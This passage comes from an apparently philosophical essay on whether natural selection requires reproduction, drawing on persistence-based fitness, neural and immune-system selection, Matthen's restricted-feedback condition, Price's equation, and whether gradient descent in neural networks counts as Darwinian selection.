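### Lasting instead of multiplying

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard addressed this question by considering organisms that are hard to count. A stand of aspens growing from one root system can add trunks for thousands of years without producing a separate offspring. If fitness means number of offspring, it is hard to say how a stand that spreads and survives could be fitter than one that dies back. Bouchard proposed understanding fitness as persistence, so that the stand that lasts longer is fitter.

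W. Ford Doolittle argued in 2014 that differential survival is a kind of natural selection even if the survivors neither reproduce nor compete. He was partly trying to defend a version of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. Critics had said that selection could not have produced such a system, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. Doolittle replied that features that help a biosphere survive should be more common among surviving biospheres than among all those that ever began.

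Differences in persistence alone can increase a kind's share of a collection, but not its number. If 500 objects each have a 90 percent chance of surviving a round and another 500 have an 80 percent chance, about 174 of the first kind and 54 of the second should remain after ten rounds. The sturdier kind grows from half of the collection to about 76 percent, while the collection shrinks from 1,000 to about 228. In the flask of bacteria, the better variant also increased in number, whereas here the sturdier kind falls from 500 to about 174.

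Persistence can still help produce something new if the survivors can change. Suppose a useful modification turns up in 1 percent of rounds. An object that fails in 10 percent of rounds has about 1 chance in 11 of acquiring the modification before it fails, while an object that fails in 1 percent of rounds has about an even chance. An early improvement in durability therefore makes a later improvement more likely. Reproduction gives a much larger advantage, because a million descendants would get a million chances in each round instead of one.

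Mathieu Charbonneau offered a different argument that selection can occur without reproduction. Reproduction supplies a population with new members and makes them resemble earlier ones. Charbonneau called these roles generation and memory, and argued that processes without parents and offspring could fill them. For example, a potter might throw pots in many shapes, record which ones sell, and consult the record when deciding what to make next. Shapes that sell become common, and occasional slips of the hand introduce new ones. The potter provides generation and the record provides memory, without any pot being the parent of another. François Papale later revised Lewontin's conditions similarly, so that they no longer mention reproduction.

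The potter example is closer to animal learning than the aspen example is, since a rat's actions do not last either. Each lever press is over in a moment, and the rat's brain keeps a trace of its result. But Godfrey-Smith had this kind of case in mind when he distinguished retention by a central mechanism from retention through reproduction. He and Charbonneau could agree on everything that happens in the workshop and disagree only about whether to call it natural selection.

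### Garson's generalized theory

Whether selection requires copying also matters to philosophers who use selection to explain functions. The traditional theory ties the heart's function to our ancestors' reproductive success. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends what he calls the generalized selected effects theory, under which an activity can also be a trait's function if it caused that trait to be retained in a population while others were lost.

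Garson's main example is neurons. They do not form lines of parents and offspring, but some last longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. Garson holds that a neuron, or part of one, gains a new function if it outlasts its rivals because of something it does. This kind of competition occurs in newborn mice, where several nerve cells connect to each muscle fiber and all but one withdraw within a few weeks. Trial-and-error learning can also create new functions, in his view. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one does, and the piercing cry then acquires a function that evolution did not give it.

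Garson's main argument is that his theory explains the same things as the traditional theory. People accept the traditional theory because it explains how a trait's effects can help account for its presence, and how a trait can malfunction. If the piercing cry is now common because it brought the father, then its effect helps explain its presence, and a cry that fails to bring him has malfunctioned. Since we can explain both without mentioning copying, Garson concludes that requiring copying is arbitrary.

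In Kingsbury's example, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function. This seems to show that requiring copying is not arbitrary. Garson agrees that the rocks have no function, but he excludes them by requiring instead that retention occur in a population, defined as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. When rocks lie scattered along a beach, the loss of one does not help the others last. The nerve connections in the mouse affect one another because each can stay on the muscle fiber only if the others withdraw.

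Some critics have objected that the notion of a population does not do what Garson needs, or that he chose it only to avoid counterexamples. He replies that functions are part of nature and do not depend on anyone's interests, so the relevant populations must also exist whether or not researchers find them useful. Individuals that affect one another's survival form such a population. This is a good answer to the charge that the condition is arbitrary, but a critic could still object that rocks lying close together in heavy surf meet it too, since a hard rock grinds down its softer neighbors and so affects how long they last.

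The condition also creates a difficulty for Garson's allies. He thinks it plausible that some parts of ecosystems have functions on his view, and cites Bouchard and Doolittle. But Doolittle explicitly allowed selection among things that do not compete. Biospheres on distant planets do not affect one another's survival, so they do not form a population in Garson's sense, even if many of them perish. The argument for Gaia therefore requires dropping the condition, but then scattered rocks would count as a population again.

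Garson's condition resembles competition, one of Godfrey-Smith's five properties that come in degrees. But Godfrey-Smith considers a population with little competition a less clear case of selection, whereas Garson treats interaction as a requirement for having a function. Garson's account explains how functions can arise within a single lifetime, which the traditional theory has trouble doing. It does not imply that nerve connections could evolve complex new features as a population of organisms can.

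### A simulated population of behaviors

One could instead try to add copying to the account of learned behavior. McDowell (2004), in *A computational model of selection by consequences*, built a simulated organism whose possible behaviors reproduce. These behaviors exist side by side, unlike the presses in the sequence. The model usually has 100 behaviors, each with a number from 0 to 1,023, and a block of these numbers stands for pressing the lever.

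In each round, the organism emits one behavior from the repertoire. Pairs of behaviors then become parents, and their offspring form the next generation. According to Emory University, the program picks parents at random if the emitted behavior earned no reward. If it did earn one, the program favors behaviors whose numbers are close to that of the rewarded behavior.

Offspring combine the features of two parents. In one version of the model, the program writes each number as ten binary digits and takes each digit of the offspring from one parent or the other. The numbers 481 and 496 differ in two binary digits, so their offspring can be 480, 481, 496 or 497. Now and then a mutation changes a digit. Changing the last digit of 481 gives 480, which probably represents much the same action, while changing the first gives 993, which represents a very different action.

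McDowell tested the organism on random-interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and the next press collects it. Live animals on such schedules press faster when rewards come more often, but with diminishing returns. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein described the pattern with the equation

R = k × r / (r + rₑ)

where R is the rate of pressing, r is the rate of reward for pressing, k is the highest rate the animal could reach, and rₑ represents rewards from everything else it might do. If k is 100 presses a minute and rₑ is 20 rewards an hour, then 20 rewards an hour for pressing will produce 50 presses a minute. Tripling the rewards to 60 an hour raises this only to 75, and tripling them again to 180 raises it to 90.

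The simulated organism's rate of pressing followed the same kind of curve, although the program's rules don't include the equation. McDowell and Caron (2007) repeated the test with a newer version of the equation, which has an extra exponent to better fit the behavior of live animals. This version also described the organism's steady response rates well.

Later simulations offered the organism two sources of reward at once. Animals in this situation roughly obey the matching law. In its simplest form, if one lever yields two thirds of the rewards, the animal makes two thirds of its presses there. Animals tend to press the richer lever slightly less than this, so newer equations include an exponent, often near 0.8, which would give that lever about 64 percent of the presses. The simulated organism's choices also fit these equations.

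McDowell took the original experiments to suggest that whatever produces an animal's responding is computationally equivalent to Darwinian selection. But two processes can be equivalent in this sense and still work differently inside. In 2006 Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung proved that matching is a general outcome when connections between neurons change according to how reward and neural activity vary together. Their explanation involves no population of behaviors and no copying. Since both mechanisms produce matching, observing it in an animal gives us little reason to prefer either one.

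More detailed comparisons could help. *Monkey See Computer Do* (Chi, 2019) compared the simulation's behavior with that of two rhesus monkeys in similar environments, where 33 pairs of reward schedules followed one another without any signal of the change. An animal's behavior during such changes can distinguish between models that make the same predictions once behavior has settled. This is still only evidence about behavior, so finding out whether behaviors reproduce in monkeys' brains would also require studying the brains.

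The model does not fit Hull's framework perfectly either. Only the emitted behavior interacts with the environment, so it is the only interactor in that round. How much the other behaviors reproduce depends on how closely they resemble it. It is as if one deer escaped a wolf and every deer that looked like it then had more fawns. An interaction with the environment does cause the program to copy some behaviors more than others, but most of the copies come from behaviors that took no part in that interaction.

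### Copying between groups of neurons

Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and their colleagues asked whether neurons could do the copying. Their first proposal, from 2008, was that neurons could copy patterns of connections. It relies on the fact that many neural connections grow stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one.

Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B in one group, and a second group has counterparts of A and B that are not yet connected. Each neuron in the first group also sends signals to its counterpart in the second. When A fires, it makes B fire a moment later, and their counterparts fire in the same order. After enough repetitions, a strong connection forms from A's counterpart to B's, and the second group then has the same wiring as the first.

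The simplest version of this copying process produces errors. If neuron A connects to B and B connects to C, then A also fires before C, so the second group may form a direct connection from A's counterpart to C's that the first group never had. Fernando and his colleagues added mechanisms that correct errors and keep activity from circulating around the network. These mechanisms made copying more accurate in simulations, and the researchers then used the copying process to evolve patterns of connections.

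In 2010 Fernando, Szathmáry and Richard Goldstein proposed a faster method that copies activity instead of wiring. It uses groups of neurons that can each stay on or off, so a group of ten might hold the pattern 1101001110. When a gate opens between two groups, the second takes on the pattern of the first, with occasional errors. If useful patterns are more likely to pass through the gates, they spread, and copying errors supply new variants. A later model by Szathmáry's group used networks that store several patterns each. Some networks were trained on the better outputs of others, and the population found solutions that none of the networks had stored at the start.

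All of these are computer models. They show that copying could happen in a brain with suitable connections, but neither they nor McDowell's simulations show that it happens in a living brain. Some components of the neural models are more realistic than others, but evidence that neurons strengthen their connections in the required way does not show that they are arranged into a system for copying.

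Even if it has, Godfrey-Smith's doubts about prions would apply, since copying a pattern also only changes neurons that were already there. But neurons give selection many more variants than a protein that is either normal or misshapen. A group of ten on-off neurons can hold 1,024 patterns, and the receiving group takes on whichever one the sender has, including any errors. To show that a brain copies patterns this way, a researcher would have to follow a pattern from one group of neurons to another and find that a new error in one copy reappears in the copies made from it.

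## May feedback direct the variation?

In the models of copying between neurons, new patterns arise when one group of neurons miscopies another's pattern, and a mistake's usefulness does not make it more likely. Many people think all selection must work this way. The usual contrast is with Lamarckian inheritance, in which an animal changes during its life to suit its needs and passes the change to its offspring. Campbell included the requirement in his phrase "blind variation and selective retention". Hull, Langman and Glenn left it out of their definition. The philosopher Mohan Matthen argued for a version of it in a commentary on their 2001 article.

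### What "blind" means

Calling variation "blind" or "random" can mean any of three things:

- Nothing causes the variation.
- All variants are equally likely.
- A variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would be useful.

No one in this dispute has to claim that variation is uncaused or that all variants are equally likely. *Antibody Dynamics Simulation* explains that when B cells mutate their antibody genes, an enzyme called AID changes cytosine, one of the four bases in DNA, into uracil. The cell's repair machinery then puts in random substitutes. The mutations therefore have a known cause, and some are more likely than others because they begin at cytosines. But neither fact implies that the cell tends to produce the mutations it needs.

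It is hard to establish whether variation is independent of usefulness, because the variants we see are the useful ones that survived. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing each to a virus that kills most of them. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. If resistance arose by mutation beforehand, a few cultures should have had a great many survivors, descended from early mutants, and most should have had few or none. The numbers varied enormously between cultures, so most of the mutations had occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

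### Matthen's restricted feedback

Matthen's argument starts from what was new in Darwin's theory:

1. Earlier explanations of adaptation relied on something sensitive to adaptive value, such as a designer who could tell what would work or a body that responded to its own needs.
2. Darwin explained adaptation by a process that has no such sensitivity.
3. A general account of selection should keep this feature, because it is what made the theory new.
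4. If the results of meeting the environment could alter how copying works, the process could become sensitive to adaptive value again.
5. So the environment may change which variants are left to be copied, but it may not change the copying process itself.

Under the condition of restricted feedback, the environment may affect which things are copied but not how they are copied. Suppose an office copies a stack of letters every day, and the staff first throw out the letters that brought no replies. This changes what goes into the machine. If they also adjusted the machine to alter letters in ways that seemed to attract replies, they would change the copying process. Wolves that eat slow deer are like staff who only throw letters out, because they affect which deer are left to breed but not how a deer's genes pass to its fawns.

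Matthen concluded that the immune system doesn't meet the condition. When B cells bind an antigen, the binding helps to start a response in which those cells divide and mutate their antibody genes, so contact with the environment affects the copying itself as well as which cells survive. The body's machinery for this response also evolved because it favors cells that fit the antigen, which looks like the sensitivity to adaptive value that Darwin's theory did without.

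This verdict depends on how much "the copying process" includes. Bacteria divide faster in a rich broth than in a poor one, and a strain that digests the available sugar well divides faster than one that digests it badly. If the condition rules out environments that speed up copying, it also rules out much ordinary natural selection. Matthen's condition is more plausible if it permits effects on how often something is copied and forbids only effects on what the copies are like. An antigen that only made matching B cells multiply, as in Burnet's original theory, would then not violate the condition, and the argument that the immune system violates it would rest on mutation.

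Many bacteria respond to DNA damage by making enzymes that copy DNA less accurately, so a harsh environment can raise their mutation rate. Even this reading would imply that these bacteria have stopped evolving by natural selection, which few biologists would say.

### A rat described in two ways

Matthen thought that for operant behavior the answer might depend on notation. In one description of the learning, an urn holds two balls marked "hard" and eight marked "soft". Before each lever press, the rat's brain in effect draws a ball at random, reads it and puts it back. Whenever a press earns food, another ball with the same mark is added. After one rewarded hard press, three of the eleven balls are marked "hard", so the chance of a hard press has risen from 20 percent to about 27 percent. Reward changes the urn's contents but not how balls are drawn or copied, so feedback is restricted.

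The rat can also be described without the urn, using two numbers, the chance of a hard press and a count that determines how far each reward shifts that chance. The chance starts at 0.2 and the count at 10. After a rewarded hard press, the chance becomes 3/11 and the count becomes 11. This description gives the same predictions as the urn for every later press, but it contains no population whose members could be copied. Under this description, reward changes the mechanism that produces presses, and feedback is unrestricted.

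If the choice between these descriptions is only a matter of convenience, we cannot use the condition to decide whether learning is selection. But one description might be more accurate, since a brain could contain something like the urn or something more like the two numbers. As with copying, we cannot determine which from records of behavior alone.

### Would Lamarckian inheritance be selection?

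Hull, Langman and Glenn would accept Lamarckian inheritance as part of a selection process if anyone found it. They think that whether variation is directed in a given case is a factual question, which the definition of selection should not settle in advance.

Something close to the case they had in mind may exist in bacteria. When a virus attacks, some bacteria cut out a piece of its DNA and store it in their own genome, in a region called CRISPR. The stored piece lets a bacterium recognize and destroy the same virus later, and its descendants inherit it. Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf argued in 2009 that this is genuinely Lamarckian, because the environment causes a specific, heritable change that protects against its cause. A bacterium sometimes stores a piece of its own DNA by mistake, which can kill it. Bacteria with useful pieces then outgrow those without them. This last step still seems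 to be selection, however the bacteria acquired the useful pieces.

Hull and his co-authors have a good reply to anyone who says that directed variation rules out selection, but it is a weaker reply to Matthen's underlying concern. He wanted the word "selection" to mark a distinctive explanation of adaptation, one that assumes that nothing in the process is already good at finding what works. If a process can count as selection whether or not its variation is directed, then calling it selection does not tell us how much of the resulting adaptation selection explains. In the CRISPR case, part of the explanation is a mechanism that makes useful changes far more often than ordinary mutation would.

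Their definition does exclude the most extreme case. If every giraffe stretched its neck to the ideal length and all had the same number of calves, the species would become well adapted through a Lamarckian process, without unequal copying and therefore without selection.

### Aimed at a place, not at an improvement

The immune system is a useful test because researchers can measure its mutations directly. The enzyme AID acts mainly on the part of the antibody gene that encodes the binding site. A mutation there is more likely to improve binding than one in a gene for digesting sugar, so in a sense the body mutates where mutation is useful. But Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines* notes that AID sometimes hits other parts of the genome, and that these errors cause most human B cell lymphomas.

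Within the right region, the mutations do not appear to be aimed. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* uses estimates that about 50 percent of them have no effect, 30 percent are lethal to the cell and 20 percent change how tightly the antibody binds. Most mutations that affect an antibody make it worse. A mechanism that directed mutations toward improvements would not produce so many lethal ones.

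The targeting is also the same whatever the infection. Every B cell inherits a mechanism that mutates binding sites, which natural selection favored among our ancestors. An influenza virus does not redirect the mutations toward changes that would help against influenza. Because the targeting involves no feedback from the current antigen, it supports Matthen's verdict less than it may seem to.

### B cells that stop mutating

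Recent experiments have found another kind of feedback in B cells, which mature in germinal centers, temporary structures in organs such as the lymph nodes. In one zone they compete for help from T cells, another kind of immune cell, and in another they divide and mutate. A B cell that gets unusually strong help can divide many times in a row before it competes again, and its descendants may take over an entire germinal center of about 2,000 cells within days. In *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025) asked how these cells could avoid ruining their antibody through mutation as they divide.

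The usual estimate of the mutation rate is one mutation per 1,000 bases per cell generation. At that rate, a daughter cell has roughly a two-thirds chance of inheriting an unchanged copy of the 300 or so bases the researchers examined. Ten rounds of division produce 1,024 cells, of which only about 18 would still have the original sequence. If the cells mutated only once, after the last division, about 683 would. In 12 germinal centers from mice, an average of 32 percent of the cells sampled from the dominant family shared a single sequence, probably that of the cell that began the burst. Only 21 of the team's 120,000 simulations with a constant mutation rate reached the share seen in the corresponding germinal center.

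Pae and colleagues then forced some B cells to divide rapidly with a treatment that gave them extra T cell help. The mutation rate fell from 0.95 to 0.17 per 1,000 bases per daughter cell. Mutation stopped during the first two days of expansion and later resumed at close to its normal rate. The cells still made AID, but they divided so fast that they mostly skipped the brief resting phase of the cell cycle in which mutation takes place.

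The treatment delivered antigen through a molecule other than the antibody, so it shows that strong T cell help reduces mutation regardless of why a cell receives that help. A second team, led by Julia Merkenschlager and Michel Nussenzweig, found that B cells with higher affinity (tighter binding) divided more often but mutated less per division, as Rockefeller University reports. T cell help again shortened the phases in which cells mutate. These results come from mice, and the team still planned to check them in humans.

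Pae and colleagues simulated germinal centers with and without the pause in mutation, 1,000 times each. When cells could mutate after every division, binding got worse on average as a burst of divisions went on, and the germinal centers ended up smaller and with lower affinity. Delaying mutation until the last division prevented most of this loss. The pause in real mice seems to be slightly incomplete, since a complete pause would have left even more cells with the original sequence than the researchers found.

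### What the pause means for each side

Matthen's conclusion about the immune system has better support now than it had in 2001. A B cell's success in getting help from T cells changes how faithfully it passes its antibody genes to its descendants. So even if we allow feedback to affect how often cells divide, it also affects the copying process itself.

Matthen's reason for imposing the condition has become harder to apply, though. The B cell's machinery responds to how well its present antibody works, but it has no information about which new mutation would work better. B cells therefore lack an essential feature of Darwin's theory if his achievement was to explain adaptation without any sensitivity to success, but not if it was to explain adaptation without foresight. I think the second reading captures more of what made the theory surprising, and it would require Matthen to forbid only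 feedback that makes new variants more likely to be useful.

Hull, Langman and Glenn can accept the findings without changing their definition, because the cells still vary, interact with antigen and copy their genes unequally. But germinal centers meet the definition with or without the pause, although the two kinds improved antibodies very differently in the simulations. Godfrey-Smith's fidelity of heredity does differ between them, because with the pause, successful B cells raise their fidelity while they multiply and lower it again when they need new variants.

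### Measuring how far variation is directed

If direction comes in degrees, we can ask how much of a change selection accounts for. An equation that George Price published in 1970 offers a way to start:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × d) / w̄

Here z is the value of a parent's trait, w is the parent's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and d is the average difference in the trait between the parent's offspring and the parent. The first term, which contains a covariance, measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more offspring. The second term, an average, measures how much offspring differ from their parents.

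Suppose half of a group of giraffes have necks of 180 centimeters and leave one calf each, and the other half have necks of 200 centimeters and leave three. For simplicity, each calf has one parent. If calves match their parents, the average neck length rises from 190 to 195 centimeters, and the first term accounts for the whole increase. If every parent also stretches its neck by 4 centimeters and passes this on, the average rises to 199. Selection then accounts for 5 of the 9 centimeters and Lamarckian inheritance for 4.

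For B cells, with tightness of binding as the trait, the second term is usually negative because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. The pause brings the term closer to zero during a burst. In a Lamarckian immune system it would be positive, because daughter cells would on average bind better than their mothers. Feedback can therefore have a large effect on copying without making a process any more Lamarckian.

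The second term is an imperfect measure of direction. It could be positive because of a lucky run of mutations, or negative even though feedback had made helpful changes somewhat more common. To detect direction, we would have to compare the new variants with those that would have arisen without feedback about what works. As this feedback improves the new variants, selection among them may contribute less to adaptation. If every parent's offspring were equally good and every parent left the same number, the first term would be zero, and neither Matthen nor Hull and his co-authors would call the process selection, however well adapted the result.

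## Does a weight update meet either account?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly that input affects it, and adds up the results. In most networks the unit then applies another function to the sum, which the example below leaves out. Training changes the weights to improve the network's outputs. It usually doesn't involve breeding networks or discarding bad ones, so it is not obvious what would count as selection.

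### One gradient step

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and receives the inputs 1 and 2. Its output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If the correct output, or target, is 2, the unit's output is too low by 1.

Raising the first weight a little raises the output by the same amount, because the first input is 1. Raising the second weight has twice the effect. The steepest way to reduce the error is therefore to raise the second weight twice as much as the first. Gradient descent takes a step in this direction. For a unit this simple, the rule is

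change in weight = learning rate × error × input

where the error is the target minus the output, and the learning rate is a small number that an engineer chooses. At a rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The new weights are (0.3, 0.6) and the new output is 1.5. The error has halved, so the next step is half as long and takes the weights to (0.35, 0.7) and the output to 1.75.

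Large networks have many layers of units and billions of weights, but each weight still gets its own change, up or down by a particular amount. That change is based on how the error depends on the weight, which a procedure called backpropagation calculates.

### The same unit, trained by copying

A program could instead make four copies of the original unit and move each weight up or down by 0.1, using all four combinations. The copies would have the following weights and outputs:

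| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 1.3 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 |

The program keeps the first copy, whose output is closest to 2, and deletes the rest. It then makes four altered copies of the survivor and repeats the process.

This procedure has a population of alternatives that exist at the same time, and it copies one and discards the rest. Two of the four changes made the unit worse because the program chose them without regard to the target. Gradient descent calculates a single new set of weights from the error and adopts it, without first producing and rejecting alternatives such as a unit with weights (0.3, 0.3). This calculation requires information about whether the output was too high or too low and how each weight affects it, while the copying program requires only information about which copy did best.

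Price's equation separates improvement due to selection from improvement due to differences between parent and successor. In the copying procedure, the four copies have an average output of 1.0, the same as their parent's, so selection accounts for the whole rise to 1.3. In the gradient step, one unit has one successor. The selection term is therefore zero, and the whole rise of 0.5 comes from the difference between the successor and its parent, which was the Lamarckian part in the giraffe example.

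With only two weights, the best of four copies takes a shorter step than the gradient does, but improves the output about 95 percent as much as a gradient step of the same length would. In a network with a million weights, the best of four small random steps would on average achieve only about 0.1 percent of what a gradient step of the same length achieves. We therefore can't regard gradient descent as a quick way to find what a handful of random copies would have found anyway.

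### Are single weights the things selected?

For Hull, Langman and Glenn, selection consists of repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction, arranged so that the interaction makes replication unequal. Training has repeated cycles and something like environmental interaction, since the network receives training examples and its error depends on how it responds to them. To meet this account, training must also involve something that varies and is copied unequally.

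Individual weights are an obvious candidate, because a network has many of them and their values differ. Burgos's proposal to treat connection strengths as replicators would support this choice, though it implies that the change in any single connection is Lamarckian.

Another difficulty is that learning does not always need variation among the weights. If both weights of the two-weight unit start at 0.3, the output is 0.9. One gradient step changes the weights to 0.41 and 0.52, and the output rises to 1.45. The unit learned without any initial difference between its weights, whereas selection could not change a flask of identical bacteria until a mutation occurred. The two weights changed by different amounts because they have different inputs. This means a low S on Godfrey-Smith's scale, because what happens to a weight depends on its place in the network, much as a possum's success may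 depend on where it lives.

Other networks do need such variation. If two units in a middle layer receive the same inputs, start with the same weights and affect later units equally, gradient descent gives them identical updates, so they remain duplicates however long training lasts. Engineers avoid this by starting from random weights. Initial variation can therefore be essential to learning because it lets units develop different functions, but the updates do not copy some weights and eliminate others.

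Matthen also discussed neural networks in his 2001 commentary, where he called training by the delta rule (the formula in the example above) the antithesis of Darwinian selection. His condition of restricted feedback explains why. The error is used to calculate each weight's next value, not to determine which weights are left for copying.

The delta rule violates even the weaker version of the condition, which B cells meet, because its feedback makes new variants more likely to be useful. It raises a weight when a higher value would reduce the error and lowers it when a lower value would. Hull and his co-authors allow directed variation, so they could not object on these grounds. Their definition excludes single weights because nothing copies them, and the unit has the same two weights before and after the step, with only their values changed.

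### The whole set of weights

One could instead treat the full set of weights as the individual. The sets (0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7) would then be three generations in a line of descent.

Godfrey-Smith begins his analysis of reproduction with three criteria: there must be a new individual, particular earlier individuals must be mainly responsible for it, and parent and offspring must be of broadly the same kind. Successive sets of weights meet the last two criteria better than lever presses do, since each set comes from one definite predecessor. The first is harder, because it separates reproduction from the growth of a single individual. Programs often write the new weights over the old ones, which looks like one individual changing, but a program could produce exactly the same trained network by writing them to a different part of memory and then erasing the old set.

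Plants that spread by runners pose a similar problem. Ariew and Lewontin argued that if a tree is one individual, then so is the whole group of plants grown from one violet's runners. Runners break more easily than a trunk, but that hardly seems a good reason to count the plants differently. Where a program stores its numbers seems an even worse reason for deciding whether selection has occurred.

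Even if each update counts as reproduction, every set of weights has exactly one successor, just as a caterpillar can yield only one butterfly, so none out-reproduces another. Hull and his co-authors could call this a limiting case of selection, as they did for behavior, but that reply works less well here. A rat makes hard presses repeatedly, so their share of all presses can grow, whereas a training run seldom returns to exactly the same set of weights. We could group the sets by whether their error is above or below 0.5, for example, and say that those below became more common as training went on. But we could say the same of anything that changes steadily in one direction, including a giraffe's neck as it stretches.

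On Godfrey-Smith's scale, successive sets of weights score high on fidelity, because each differs only slightly from the last. They also score well on smoothness, since gradient descent works best when small changes in the weights have small, predictable effects. But the population has only one member at a time, so there is no variation or competition within it. S cannot be measured either, because the sets do not differ in how many successors they have. High fidelity and smoothness cannot make up for this, since in Godfrey-Smith's account they matter because they help a varied population improve by small steps.

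### Parts of the network that grow

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* proposes a better candidate. Many networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have many more weights than they need to fit their training examples. The paper suggests that the random starting weights supply abundant variation, and that gradient descent acts as a selective force that strengthens useful patterns of weights and weakens others. The competitors would then be subnetworks, groups of connected weights that perform part of the network's computation.

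A small network shows why this is more plausible than selection among single weights. It has two paths from input to output. Each path multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so the path's strength is the product of those weights. All four weights start at 0.1, so each path starts with a strength of 0.01. The first path receives an input of 2, the second receives an input of 1, and the target is 1.

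The effect of changing one weight in a path depends on the size of the other weight, so the stronger a path already is, the faster it grows. Similarly, a large colony of bacteria adds more cells per minute than a small one. If the gradient steps are small, training ends with path strengths of about 0.47 and 0.07, and the first path's share of the total rises from half to about 87 percent.

The paths also compete. As the first grows, it removes most of the error, which slows the growth of both. By itself, the second path would have reached a strength of 1. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In this network, decay would eventually eliminate the second path, because the error would settle at a level high enough to maintain the first path but not the second.

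This is the part of ordinary gradient descent that looks most like selection. It closely resembles the competition among nerve connections for a muscle fiber in newborn mice. Garson could say that the surviving path has a function, since it remained in a population of interacting rivals because of what it did.

But the paths do not multiply. There are two at the start and two at the end, or one if weight decay is used. A path becomes stronger the way a plant becomes larger, so the distinction between growth and reproduction applies here too. Selection explains the first path's growing share if we count a rise in strength as an increase in number, but otherwise the path has only grown.

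Multiplying a variant creates more copies in which the next useful change can occur, whereas strengthening a path still leaves only one path. New features can develop in that path, but they come from further directed changes to its weights, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* itself describes the process as highly directed. The random variation present before training begins looks the most Darwinian.

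### Outputs that earn rewards

Some networks choose their outputs partly by chance. An engineer can reward the good outputs, instead of comparing each one with a correct answer, and use gradient descent to make rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose a network gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B the rest of the time, and it is rewarded after giving A. If a single weight sets the odds and the learning rate is 1, the chance of A rises to about 36 percent.

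This case is similar to a rat learning to press a lever. The outputs vary, and the network produced A before anything indicated that A would succeed. The reward then made similar outputs more common. Anyone who accepts Hull, Langman and Glenn's view that lever presses undergo selection should probably accept that rewarded outputs do too.

In one respect, a network's answers during training are a better case of selection than lever presses. Some training methods have the network produce several answers to the same question and score each one relative to the group's average. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. If all four are right, every answer is average and the network does not change. Because the alternatives exist side by side and an answer's success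 depends on how the others do, there is no need to call this a limiting case.

Grantham's comparison with siblings still applies, because all the answers come from one lasting network and none is the parent of another. Godfrey-Smith's objection to learned behavior also applies, because the training program changes the weights and the changed network later gives similar answers. If this is selection among the answers, it therefore takes place through directed changes to the weights.

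*Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization (2026)* likens the gradient to selective pressure but finds that ordinary training lacks competition between individuals, because every training example has the same influence on the result. It therefore introduces natural selection among the examples. The method may be useful, but in Hull's terms the examples are part of the network's environment, so making them compete changes the pressure on the network without giving it any competitors.

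### The results side by side

The table applies the clauses of the 2001 definition and then Godfrey-Smith's five properties to each candidate. Neither Hull and his co-authors nor Godfrey-Smith made these judgments.

| Test | Single weight | Whole set of weights | Subnetwork | Rewarded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replication | No: its value changes | Only if each successor counts as a copy | No: it grows but does not multiply | Doubtful: no definite parent |
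| Variation | Yes, but learning may not need it | None at any one time | Yes, chiefly from the random start | Yes |
| Environmental interaction | Through the network | Yes | Through the network | Yes |
| Interaction makes replication unequal | No | No: one successor each | Only if growth counts as replication | Only if recurrence counts as replication |
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | High from step to step | High | High from step to step | Unclear, as with lever presses |
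| Abundance of variation (V) | High in most networks | Zero | High at the start | High unless one output dominates |
| Competition (α) | Weak, through the shared error | None | High | High if answers are scored against one another |
| Smoothness (C) | High | High | High | Depends on the reward rule |
| Intrinsic character (S) | Low | Nothing to measure | Moderate: depends on strength and on inputs | High if the reward depends on content |
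| Verdict on the 2001 definition | Not selection | A limiting case at best | Not selection | Selection if lever presses are |
| Godfrey-Smith's grade | Not a Darwinian population | Not a Darwinian population | Marginal at most | Marginal at most |

Without the limiting-case reply, there is no case that the whole set of weights undergoes selection under the 2001 definition, and only a much weaker case that outputs produced one at a time do. The case for subnetworks depends instead on the view that selection can act through persistence, since some paths outlast others without leaving descendants. Neither argument supports the case for single weights, because in most networks they all last from the start of training to the end, whatever their values.

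### Persistence without a population

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops even the requirement of a population. He proposes that a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and its present state is about as persistent as its recent ones. He shows that Lewontin's recipe is the special case in which the system is a population and the variation is among its members.

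His main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Finding the right combination by trying a random one every second would take about 10²⁵ years on average. If each wheel stops once it shows the correct letter while the others keep spinning at random, the average falls to under two minutes. If the letters must be found in a fixed order, it is about ten minutes. Both of these faster searches use a single lock that is never copied.

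Arthur includes neural networks among his examples. The unit from the beginning of this section meets his second condition, because its weights moved by (0.1, 0.2) when the error was 1 and by half as much when the error was 0.5. States with a small error therefore last longer. The unit also meets the third condition if the learning rate is low enough. At a rate of 0.5, the output would jump from 1.0 to 3.5 and then to −0.25, getting farther from the target each time.

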